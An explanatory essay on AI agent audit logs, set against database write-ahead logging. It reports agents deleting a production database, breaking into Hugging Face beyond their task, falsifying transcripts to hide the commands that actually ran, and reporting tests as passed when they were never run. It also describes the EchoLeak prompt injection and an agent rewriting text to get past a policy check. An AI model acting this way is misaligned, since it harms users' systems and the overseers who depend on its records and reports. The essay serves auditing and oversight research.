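# Append-only journals as audit trails for AI agents: what database transaction logs guarantee and what they do not

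## AI agents, their journals and the questions an audit asks

An agent journal is a log of an AI agent's actions. New records are added at the end, and existing records should not change. Databases have relied on append-only logs for decades because a database can use its record of changes to recover after a crash. When something has gone wrong, an agent's journal is also read by people who were not present and want to learn what the agent did. Some of them have no reason to trust whoever ran the agent.

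Lawmakers have begun to require such records. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act obliges high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". This obligation applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. The principle of auditability in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes further by requiring that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during and after the run.

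### Agent, harness and journal

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one word or word fragment at a time. The model cannot delete a file or send an email by itself, so it acts through tool calls, which are pieces of text in a set format that name an action and its details, such as a command to run. A separate program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) calls the program that runs this loop the harness. The harness assembles the input, including standing instructions and descriptions of the tools, sends it to the model, and executes the calls the model returns, within the permissions the user has granted. A provider usually hosts the model in a data centre, while the harness runs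 elsewhere, often on the machine where the agent does its work.

Every tool call passes through the harness, which makes it the obvious place to write the journal. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model review the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and cite the file and line for each verdict. In all sixteen, the harness was the only writer. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the best three kept an append-only log that the framework's own software wrote. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging mechanisms are mostly built into the agent's own software, while a smaller group observes the agent from outside.

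Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps such a journal. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness writes a plain-text transcript of each session to a folder in the user's home directory. The transcript records whatever passes through a tool, including any password that a command prints. The file is not encrypted, and only the operating system's file permissions protect it. The harness deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and a setting stops it from writing them at all. These arrangements are normal for a programmer's working file, but they leave the transcript with a weakness as evidence. File permissions keep other users out, but an agent that runs commands under the user's own account can alter or delete its journal unless another rule or a sandbox prevents this.

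### An empty table

In an invented example, a shop has a production database that holds its real orders and a test database, a copy on which staff try things out. Someone asks an agent to delete old orders from the test database, and the harness writes four records.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The task: delete old orders from the test database |
| 2 | The tool call that the model proposes: a deletion |
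| 3 | A human's approval |
| 4 | "Call sent" |

Then the machine stops. After the restart, the orders table in the production database is empty and the journal ends at record 4.

An auditor needs to know whether the call ran and, if it did, which database it reached. Record 2 contains the deletion command but nothing about the connection it would use, so the journal alone is not enough to identify the database. The auditor also needs to know whether the agent did anything afterwards, and whether the journal ends at record 4 because the harness wrote nothing more, the crash destroyed a later record, or somebody removed one.

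In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) cite a similar real case, a 2025 report that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody should have been changing anything. They write that a postmortem of such an event must determine which tool call ran, which automatic check evaluated it and whether a human approved. The four invented records cover only the approval, and the reader has to trust that the harness recorded it accurately.

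In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) state the auditor's questions in general terms: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. They also distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied and to assign responsibility. Auditability is a property of the system, which must leave enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence.

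That work can end without an answer. Suppose the shop claims that every deletion the agent ran was on the test database. Under Zhao's proposed rule, the records contradict the claim if they show even one deletion elsewhere. They support it only if there is evidence that they captured every deletion and that each one was on the test database. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. The shop's claim is undecidable from four records that stop at "call sent".

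### Recovery, replay, evidence

A single log may have to do three jobs, and one that is good at the first can be poor at the others.

Recovery means bringing a system back to a state from which it can carry on. Many databases do it with a write-ahead log, which records each change before the data files are updated. Recovery in agents is looser. Claude Code can resume a session from its stored transcript, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) the resume command also accepts the path of a transcript file. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) saves a conversation at intervals and holds newer messages only in memory, so a crash can lose the last few. It has another mode, for uses such as a web interface, that writes each message to the file at once but needs one file-system call per message. Losing the last few messages is a tolerable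 nuisance to a programmer resuming work, but those messages are probably the most useful ones to somebody investigating the crash.

Replay means recomputing a state or a run from the records. Anyone can work out what an account holds from its opening balance and a list of deposits and withdrawals. An agent's run is harder to recompute, because a language model draws its output at random from a probability distribution and can respond differently to the same input. Gunsilius and colleagues use this variation by resetting a coding agent and rerunning it on subsamples of its data to estimate how often it would choose the same statistical analysis. The estimate describes how the agent tends to behave, but showing which command it issued in one particular run requires a record of that command.

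An audit trail is a log that someone other than its writer uses as evidence of what happened. That person may well suspect the writer, which is rarely a concern when a database uses its log to repair itself. The term "audit trail" does not reliably distinguish these uses. Haerder and Reuter, in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (1983), use it for the log that rebuilds a database after the loss of its disk. But a sample program for bank transfers in the same paper adds an entry to a history table with every transfer, and the comment beside that instruction reads "keep audit trail", so the term also covers a history that the application keeps for itself.

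### Crashes, bad disks and people

Haerder and Reuter list the failures that a database has to expect, with rough frequencies for the machines of their day. Transactions, the units of work that must happen entirely or not at all, fail 10 to 100 times a minute, and the database undoes the half-finished work. Several times a week the whole system crashes, losing the contents of main memory but not the disk. Once or twice a year the disk fails, and recovering the data requires an older copy of the database and a log of every change since. They warn that any such list is incomplete, and theirs does not include a person deliberately changing the log.

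Modern documentation describes much the same limits. The *Reliability* chapter in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, says that committed data should survive power loss, operating-system failure and hardware failure, except failure of the permanent storage itself. A checksum on each log record guards against hardware errors and the slow decay of storage media. The chapter does not mention tampering, and there is little reason for it to, because the database reads this log to repair itself, and anyone with enough access to rewrite the log files could usually change the data directly.

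Deliberate alteration, the third kind of failure, matters most for an audit trail. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider an adversary who takes over the agent's machine at some moment and can then edit, delete or reorder records, or show different versions of the log to different people. A crash mostly harms the newest records, and a failing disk tends to leave garbage. But a person who alters a journal will try to make it read normally, as a journal that ends cleanly at "call sent" does.

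### Unaltered, complete and true

Three properties decide how much a journal can tell an auditor, and each can fail while the other two hold.

| Property | Meaning | A case in which it fails alone |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered the records since the harness wrote them | An administrator moves the record of an approval ahead of the deletion that it really followed |
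| Completeness | Every action that should have a record got one | An agent sends four emails and the harness records three |
| Truthfulness | What a record states is what happened | The harness records a failed test as passed |

The financial auditing standard ISA 315, from which Zhao borrows, makes a similar distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (no event is missing from the books).

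A journal can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that replies had gone missing in this way, or after a call with an argument that the harness rejected, in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Each of those journals looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness. Across all the harnesses they tested, 33 of 365 unaltered journals would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent. Programs that write to one log at the same time can also destroy each other's records. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a silent loss of 9.66%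 with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight.

A harness cannot prove that its journal is truthful by sealing it. Dai and colleagues made a harness called aider write a false journal in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The harness also linked its records in a hash chain, a technique for exposing later changes. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

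### Checksums, hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Engineers have four common ways of detecting a change in data, and the differences lie mostly in who can get around them.

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from the data using a public algorithm and stores alongside it. PostgreSQL's is 32 bits long. Whoever reads the data later repeats the computation, and a mismatch reveals a flipped bit or a half-written record. A checksum doesn't protect against deliberate tampering, because anyone who edits the record can compute a new checksum to match.

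A cryptographic hash is also a fingerprint that anyone can compute, but with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same fingerprint. According to definitions collected by NIST, the US standards agency, a hash has a fixed length, and changing a single bit of the data yields a completely different value. A hash therefore reveals deliberate changes as well as accidental ones, provided that the person checking obtained it from somewhere the forger could not reach. A forger who can overwrite both the record and its hash can compute a new hash to match the altered record.

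A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key to the computation. NIST's entry *message authentication code (MAC)* defines it as a cryptographic checksum that detects "both accidental and intentional modifications of data". An intruder without the key cannot produce a valid code for an altered record. But anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, because both operations use the same key. The technology publisher TechTarget explains in *What is a message authentication code (MAC)?* that a MAC therefore cannot prove who created a message.

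A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature without sharing a secret with the signer, as IEEE's *Message authentication* describes. A signature detects the same alterations as a MAC, and it also ties the record to the holder of the private key, who will find it hard to disown the record. If the harness keeps that key on the machine where the agent works, an intruder who takes over the machine may be able to sign records too.

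Suppose the harness in the invented case had signed each of its four records with a key that nobody stole. An auditor could then confirm that the harness wrote "call sent". But the signature on record 4 would still verify if the deletion had run, if it had never reached a database, or if a fifth record had once followed.

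## What an investigator needs to reconstruct an agent's actions

Someone has to decide what a journal records before anyone protects it, and omissions are hard to repair afterwards. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a fact that every record omits and that left no trace in the surviving material. For example, a valid signature on a "call sent" record is little help to an auditor who needs the name of the database if no record contains it.

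### Seven records for one deletion

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) started from the possible causes of an accident and asked what evidence would confirm each one. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. These proposals and the work of Nian and colleagues yield seven kinds of record, which the table compares with the shop's journal.

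| Record | Question it answers for the shop | What the journal holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model's full input | What led the model to propose this deletion? | The task only |
| The proposed call | What did the model ask for? | The deletion command |
| The policy check and the approval | Which rule let the call through, who approved it, and what did that person see? | An approval |
| The call as sent | Which database did the command go to, and under which account? | The words "call sent" |
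| The observed effect | Did the deletion run, and how many orders did it remove? | Nothing |
| The versions of the model, the harness and the tools | Was this the software that the shop had tested? | Nothing |
| The chain of delegation | Who set the task, and did another agent pass it on? | Nothing |

The task is only a small part of the model's input, which also contains earlier results and any files or web pages the agent has opened. Suppose the shop's agent had opened an old settings file that listed the production database's address under the label "test". An investigator without that file would probably blame the model rather than look for whoever left the file there. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing the whole input because manipulated text may be gone after the incident. They accept a version number in place of a copy for outside data and the agent's memory, unless no versions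 exist or the agent can write to its memory.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, to show how a missing input can hinder an investigation. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. An outsider cannot tell from the public advisories whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two failures might need different fixes. To determine which one occurred, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's output.

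An investigator needs both the call the model proposed and the call the harness sent, because a harness may complete a call before sending it, for instance by adding a database address and a password from its own settings. If the shop's harness did that, the model could have proposed a harmless deletion that the harness sent to the wrong database. Pustozerova and colleagues also want the journal to record the identity behind each call, because an agent may act with a user's permissions or through its own account. In the shop's case, an account that could reach only the test database would have prevented the accident.

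An approval on its own explains little. Wang and colleagues count a log as holding permission information only if it states the permission or restriction that decided whether the action could go ahead. The agent's name is not enough. An investigator also needs a record of earlier attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a human's approval for the new version. If the log holds only the final email, an investigator cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or a successful attempt to get round the rule. In the shop, the person who approved the deletion may have seen exactly what record 2 contains, a command that does not name a database.

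To establish an action's effect, Ezell and colleagues ask for the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, along with any errors. The shop could answer most of its questions with a count of the orders in both databases before and after the call.

Delegation is hard to record because it can cross several programs. In another example from Nian and colleagues, one agent hands a task to a second, which picks a third-party add-on. The add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent making the call, but not which agent set the task or that the second agent chose the add-on during the run. The shop's journal has a simpler version of this gap, since record 1 does not name the person who asked for the deletion.

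### Coverage and fidelity

A journal can mention every action and still be useless for reconstructing any of them. Nian and colleagues call an action covered if the record contains anything about it, and recoverable if enough detail survives to reconstruct what it did. They measure the two properties separately:

Action Coverage Rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

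Record Fidelity = the average, over the covered actions, of (needed fields present in the record ÷ needed fields)

Relevant actions are those a rule might cover, such as tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. The needed fields are the smallest set that would let an investigator reconstruct an action's effect on the outside world.

Suppose the shop's deletion ran and the agent did nothing more. The two relevant actions are then the approval and the deletion. The journal has something on both, so its coverage is 2 ÷ 2, or 1, the highest possible score. Suppose also that an investigator needs four facts about the deletion (the command, the database, the account and the number of rows removed) and two about the approval (the decision and who made it). The journal supplies one fact about the deletion and one about the approval, so its fidelity is the average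 of 1/4 and 1/2, or 0.375.

If the agent had also run a second deletion that left no record, coverage would fall to 2/3, but fidelity would stay at 0.375 because it averages only the actions that left some record. A journal can therefore score high on fidelity even if it records a few actions well and misses the rest. Coverage is hard to measure because its denominator is the number of actions that took place, which can't be determined from the journal alone. To count them, an evaluator needs a controlled test or a second recorder, such as the one that exposed SWE-agent's missing replies.

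Low fidelity also limits which rules an auditor can check. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable when it depends on a field that is missing from every record that could help decide it, as happened with the shop's claim under Zhao's rule. If a harness never records the database name, an auditor can't check "no deletions in production" for any run, however many other events the harness logs.

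The evidence about existing systems is weaker than the definitions. None of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed met all their conditions for an audit, and only two had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Their automated scan of the source code of six open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings. Nearly two thirds concern tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings are at best an indirect sign of poor records, since they did not measure coverage or fidelity on any running system. The scanner is their own, and it put only 134 of the findings in its highest confidence tier. When they ran a later version of the scanner on another project, OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

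They offer more direct evidence that keeping better records is practical. Aegis, a checkpoint built by some of the same researchers, sits between the model and its tools and records each call's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. It recorded which program made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

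### Diagnosis from partial logs

*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) tried to measure the effects of missing records on organisations that rent a model from a vendor and see only part of what it does. Lim simulated 1.35 million payment disputes, handled by programmed agents that were honest, careless or inclined to fail where the organisation could see least. A failure counted as diagnosed when the available evidence was enough to reconstruct what had happened.

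| Logs of the agent's inputs and outputs | Failures diagnosed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Partial | 37.41% |
| Complete | 78.57% |

All the data are synthetic, and Lim presents the experiment as a check on the concept, not a description of real payment systems. The direction of the result was almost certain in advance, because the simulation's rules determine how much evidence is enough. The more interesting result is that complete logs of inputs and outputs still left about a fifth of failures unexplained. Fixing the model's version made an even larger difference: diagnosis succeeded in 5.31% of cases when the vendor had not fixed the version and in 99.87% when it had. These figures are averages over 20 selected combinations of access, so other records that happened to accompany the better logs may account for some of each gap. They do suggest that a small field such as the version number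 is worth recording alongside the bulky ones.

### The agent's own account

A coding agent usually ends its work with a short message about what it did, and its user often reads only that message. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such messages with the harness's log of tool calls, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. They used a language model to split each final message into separate claims, then matched the claims to logged actions by file name or command where they could and with the model's help elsewhere.

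In the 5,115 sessions with both a final message and a log, the messages left out 90.6% of the actions on average. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. Much of the omission is due to brevity. The scoring rule counts each claim as covering at most one action, so a message with four claims about 59 actions is scored as omitting at least 93% of them, even if one claim fairly sums up twenty edits. In a second test, a model that saw only the message was asked to list the types of action in the log. It scored 0.202 on average on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed actions.

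False or unsupported claims matter more to an investigator than brevity, because a short account can still be accurate. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the text of the test files, not run them. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no such command. The study cannot establish how common these claims are. When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found support in the log for 36, while the language model they had used as a judge marked 66 as supported. They decided that the model was too lenient and drew no conclusions from its overall rate.

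When an agent had done what it planned, its message followed the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more closely the order of events in its message resembled the plan instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not infer intent to deceive, and they leave the cause open. Whatever the cause, the pattern is a problem for investigators, because they are often investigating a departure from the plan.

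All of the sessions involved coding, and 82.9% came from one harness, Claude Code. The comparison assumes the harness's log is accurate, although harnesses can lose records. The study therefore measures how far the agent's message departs from the log, and cannot detect errors that appear in both.

The shop's agent never wrote a final message because the machine stopped first. Someone could resume the session and ask whether the deletion ran. Unless the agent checked the databases, though, it would have to answer from the stored transcript, which ends at "call sent", so even a confident answer would add no evidence to the four records.

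### The Hugging Face attack

A real investigation in 2026 had far more material than the shop's auditor but still had gaps. In July, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation organisation METR, work at its offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board.

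These data lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and the researchers had to reconstruct the timestamps on their charts. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only after the researchers pointed out gaps in an earlier one. The volume was also a problem, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The agents had also worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found such falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the falsification it saw was on a small scale. A record of the proposed call therefore cannot replace a record of what ran, because someone could check the listed command against the rules when the machine had executed a different one.

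Hugging Face's own analysis counted more than 17,600 actions by the intruders between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. But the company did not have the agents' traces. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that it asked OpenAI for them, and notes that prompt histories and tool activity would let researchers reconstruct events without relying entirely on a company's own account. The victim of an agent's action may therefore have the best record of its effect but no access to the input that led to the action.

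### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and specialists disagree about whether a journal should keep it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain it because it may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan. They cite a test of an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a strategy to cheat by skipping software tests. Pustozerova and colleagues would save all of it, partly to help identify attacks on the reasoning process. METR's findings also support keeping the reasoning. The transcripts showed, as a list of commands could not have, that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

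Others omit the agent's written reasoning or keep only a hash of it. Nian and colleagues base their measures on actions and do not list written reasoning among the items. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026) proposes a record format with an optional field for a cryptographic hash of the reasoning, but no field for the text. The hash is useful only if somebody has kept the text to compare with it.

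Sharif uses hashes to protect privacy, and a model's reasoning can easily repeat personal details from its input. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty unedited excerpts, citing its intellectual property. Ezell and colleagues concede that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. The harness may also never receive the full text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning entries in only 11.5% of their sessions, with a median length of 40 characters, and took them to be summaries.

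An agent's reasoning is most worth keeping for investigating why the agent acted. If the shop's journal included a line of reasoning that treated the production address as the test address, the auditor would know to check the settings file and could confirm or rule out the mistake there. The auditor could not use the reasoning to establish that the deletion ran or which database it reached. Reasoning is therefore worth storing as a lead that needs checking, under tighter access than the rest of the journal.

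### What the law asks, and a draft format

European law requires much less than these lists. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record logs automatically. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Six months is much longer than Claude Code's default of 30 days, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that it may still be too short if an attacker plants material gradually and the attack is discovered late.

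Pustozerova and colleagues note that the three articles do not prescribe fields for tool calls, delegation or changes to an agent's memory. The articles also do not require tamper-evident logs. A provider could apparently satisfy them with an ordinary file that an administrator can edit, as long as it records the right events and is kept for long enough.

These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law that postponed them, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Annex III covers uses including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, while Annex I concerns products. An agent that tidies a shop's databases would probably fall outside both lists, so its records would depend on the choices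 of the shop and whoever built the harness.

No agreed format covers everything an investigator needs. Sharif's proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF does not endorse individual drafts, and the first version, from March 2026, was due to expire on 29 September 2026. The draft requires every record to include a time, an identifier and version for the agent, the type of action and its outcome, but the versions of the model and the tool are optional.

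The draft has two weaknesses when it comes to answering the shop's questions. It stores a hash of a tool call's parameters, not the parameters themselves. An auditor who suspected a particular command could hash it and look for a match, but would need the exact original text. The draft also requires every record to give an outcome of success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. None of these would be accurate for a record that the harness writes before the call returns, such as the shop's record 4.

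## How a write-ahead log brings a database through a crash

A database logs each change while the transaction is still running and may yet fail, so it faces the same difficulty as a harness that writes "call sent" before the call returns. To handle this, the database adds another record when the transaction commits, meaning that it finishes and its changes become permanent. After a crash, the database undoes the changes of any transaction that has no commit record.

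### Half a transaction on disk

A database stores its tables on disk in fixed-size blocks called pages. To change a row, it reads the row's page into memory, edits that copy and writes it back to disk later, often after many more edits. Until then the page is dirty, meaning the copy in memory has changes that the disk lacks. The database can write dirty pages back in any order.

Suppose a customer buys two mugs from the shop. The transaction lowers the stock count on one page and marks the order as paid on another. If the power fails when only the stock page has reached the disk, the database shows two fewer mugs in stock but no paid order for them. If neither page has reached the disk, the database has no record of the sale, although the customer may already have a receipt.

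A database could prevent some of this by restricting when it writes pages, but the restrictions cause other problems. It could write every changed page to disk before confirming a commit. PostgreSQL did something close to this up to version 7.0, according to *Overview*, part of an online guide to its internals. It made the operating system write to disk whenever a page changed in memory, which made inserts and updates very slow. A database could also keep a page off the disk until every transaction that changed it has finished. Mohan, Haderle and colleagues (1992) point out in *ARIES* that transactions on a busy page may overlap so much that the page always contains unfinished work, so the database can never write it.

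ARIES (Algorithm for Recovery and Isolation Exploiting Semantics), a recovery method from IBM, lets a database write a page before the transactions that changed it have committed. It also lets the database confirm a commit before writing the changed pages. Both require the database to write its log at the right moments.

### The two write-ahead rules

Each change gets a log record that identifies the transaction and the page. The record also contains the information needed to undo the change and to redo it. For the mugs, these could be the old and new stock counts, 10 and 8. A record can instead describe an operation, such as "subtract 2", which the database reverses by adding 2.

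New log records, like changed pages, start out in memory, where a crash would destroy them. To keep them, the database forces the log, which means writing every record up to a chosen point to stable storage. Mohan and colleagues define this as storage that stays intact and available through system failures. An ordinary disk comes fairly close, and keeping an identical copy of the log on a second device makes the storage more stable.

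ARIES follows two rules. First, the database may not overwrite a page on disk with a changed version until the log records of those changes, or at least their undo information, are on stable storage. Second, a transaction is not complete until all its log records, including the commit record, are on stable storage with their redo information.

The rules cover both ways the disk can be wrong after a crash. If a page reached the disk with changes from an unfinished transaction, the log already contains the information the database needs to undo them. If a committed change never reached the disk, the database can redo it from the log.

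The commit rule still makes each transaction wait for a disk write, but the database has to write only log records, which are usually much smaller than the data pages. Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* explains that the database doesn't have to write the pages at every commit because it can redo their changes from the log. Transactions that commit at nearly the same moment can also share one write. PostgreSQL's *WAL Configuration* describes a setting that delays the write by a set number of microseconds so that more transactions can share it.

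### Sequence numbers and checkpoints

Every log record has a log sequence number (LSN), which increases from one record to the next. The LSN is usually the record's position in the log, which PostgreSQL measures in bytes. Each page also stores the LSN of the record for its latest change. The database briefly locks a page while it makes a change and adds the record to the log, so the log lists each page's changes in the order they happened.

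To obey the page rule, the database reads a page's LSN before writing the page to disk and forces the log to disk up to that point. After a crash, it compares the page's LSN with that of a log record. If the page's LSN is lower, the page lacks the record's change; otherwise, the page already has it. This comparison matters most for records that describe operations, since subtracting 2 twice would leave the shop with six mugs instead of eight.

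Each record also contains the LSN of the previous record from the same transaction. The database can follow these links backwards to undo one transaction without reading other transactions' records.

With checkpoints, recovery does not have to read the log from its beginning. In ARIES, a checkpoint lists the running transactions and the dirty pages. For each dirty page, it gives the LSN from which the copy on disk may lack changes. The database can make this list without pausing transactions or writing dirty pages to disk. Once the checkpoint is on stable storage, the database records its location in a fixed place where recovery will look for it. If a crash interrupts a checkpoint, recovery uses the previous one.

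### Two transactions and a crash

Suppose the shop's production database had crashed on an earlier day, while a customer and an employee were using it. Transaction T1 is the customer's purchase of two mugs, order 501. In T2, the employee is withdrawing a lamp from sale and cancelling order 502, which was for one of those lamps. Page A holds the stock counts, page B the catalogue and page C the orders. To keep the example short, the LSNs count records instead of bytes, and the checkpoint is one record, although ARIES writes at least two.

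| LSN | Transaction | Page | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Checkpoint: no running transactions, no dirty pages |
| 2 | T1 | A | Mugs in stock: 10 → 8 |
| 3 | T2 | B | Lamp: on sale → withdrawn |
| 4 | T1 | C | Order 501: unpaid → paid |
| 5 | T2 | A | Lamps in stock: 5 → 0 |
| 6 | T1 | None | Commit |
| 7 | T2 | C | Order 502: open → cancelled |
| 8 | T2 | B | Lamp price: 40 → 0 |

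The database wrote page A to disk just after record 5, so the copy there includes changes from both transactions. It had not written pages B and C since the checkpoint. T1's commit forced the log to disk through record 6, and a background process then wrote record 7. Record 8 was still in memory when the machine stopped.

The stale copy of page C on disk is a problem because it lists order 501 as unpaid, although T1 committed. Page B is also stale, but it lacks only T2's changes, which should not survive anyway. Page A is up to date, but it contains the lamp count of a transaction that never finished. The loss of record 8 in the crash is harmless because the page rule prevented the database from writing the new price to disk before record 8, so the new price was lost too.

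Recovery begins with the analysis pass, in which the database reads forward from the checkpoint to the last surviving record, number 7, without changing any page. It puts T1 and T2 on a list of running transactions and removes T1 when it reaches the commit record, so only T2 will need undoing. It also lists the pages that may be stale, with the first record after the checkpoint that changed each: A from record 2, B from record 3 and C from record 4. Repeating has to start at the lowest of these, record 2. Page A is on the list even though the database had already written it to disk, because the log does not show that write. Mohan and colleagues do not expect databases to log such writes.

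In the redo pass, the database reads forward from record 2 and repeats every change that a page lacks. Page A has LSN 5 on disk, so the database skips records 2 and 5. It repeats record 3 on page B and records 4 and 7 on page C, and updates each page's LSN as it goes.

Recovery repeats records 3 and 7 even though they belong to T2, which the database is about to undo. Mohan and colleagues call this "repeating history" and concede that some of it may be unnecessary, but it keeps the LSNs on the pages reliable. If recovery skipped an unfinished transaction's change and then repeated a later, committed change to the same page, the page would get the later LSN, which would wrongly indicate that the page also contained the skipped change. The undo pass could then reverse a change that was not there. Repeating everything returns the pages to their state at the crash, as far as the surviving log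 describes it, and the database can then roll back T2 as it would during normal operation.

In the undo pass, the database works backwards through T2's records, 7, 5 and 3. It reopens order 502, sets the lamp stock back to 5 and puts the lamp back on sale. It adds a compensation record to the log for each reversal, then a final record marking the end of T2. If several transactions were unfinished, it would undo them all in a single backward sweep, always taking the remaining record with the highest LSN next.

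| Page | On disk at the crash | After redo | After undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stock | 8 mugs, 0 lamps (LSN 5) | 8 mugs, 0 lamps (LSN 5) | 8 mugs, 5 lamps (LSN 9) |
| B: catalogue | Lamp on sale (older LSN) | Lamp withdrawn (LSN 3) | Lamp on sale (LSN 10) |
| C: orders | 501 unpaid, 502 open (older LSN) | 501 paid, 502 cancelled (LSN 7) | 501 paid, 502 open (LSN 8) |

The customer's purchase is intact, and the employee has to start again. The database repairs the pages in memory and writes them to disk later under the usual rules. The three compensation records are numbered 8, 9 and 10. The record that the crash destroyed was also number 8, so the finished log has no gap in its numbering where that record was.

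### A second crash during recovery

The machine can fail again before recovery ends. Suppose it stops after compensation records 8 and 9 reach stable storage but before record 10 does. At the next restart, the redo pass repeats history, which now includes the two compensation records. Order 502 is therefore open and the lamp stock is 5 before the undo pass begins, so the undo pass should not reverse records 7 and 5 again.

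ARIES prevents this with an extra field in each compensation record that holds the LSN of the next record to undo. Record 8, which reversed record 7, points to record 5, and record 9, which reversed record 5, points to record 3. In the new undo pass, the database starts from T2's latest record, number 9, follows its pointer to record 3 and reverses only that change. If the second crash had destroyed records 8 and 9 too, the page rule would have kept their changes off the disk, and the database could safely start again from record 7.

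Reversing a change twice is harmless if the log holds old values, because setting the lamp stock to 5 twice still gives 5. If record 5 had held the operation "subtract 5", a second reversal would add 5 again and leave the shop with ten lamps. Mohan and colleagues report that some systems of the time did repeat reversals. IBM's IMS could undo the same change several times. AS/400, DB2 and NonStop SQL could also undo their own compensation records. Both behaviors had caused severe problems for customers.

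ARIES never undoes a compensation record, and it writes at most one for each change, however often the machine crashes. A database can therefore calculate how much log space it would need to roll back its running transactions and reserve that much.

Compensation records also allow a reversal that is not the exact reverse of the original change. For example, one transaction may add an entry to page 10 of an index, and another may move the entry to page 20 before the first commits. To undo the addition, the database has to find the entry and delete it from page 20. The compensation record describes that deletion, so a later redo pass can repeat it without searching the index again.

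### PostgreSQL's whole pages and missing undo pass

PostgreSQL follows both write-ahead rules but has a simpler recovery procedure. At a checkpoint it writes all dirty pages to disk, so the data files contain every change from before the checkpoint began. By default, it starts a checkpoint every five minutes, or sooner if the log is about to exceed 1 gigabyte. More frequent checkpoints make recovery faster but add disk writes during normal operation. After a checkpoint, PostgreSQL can delete or reuse log files that recovery no longer needs. If the administrator has set up an archive, it archives them first.

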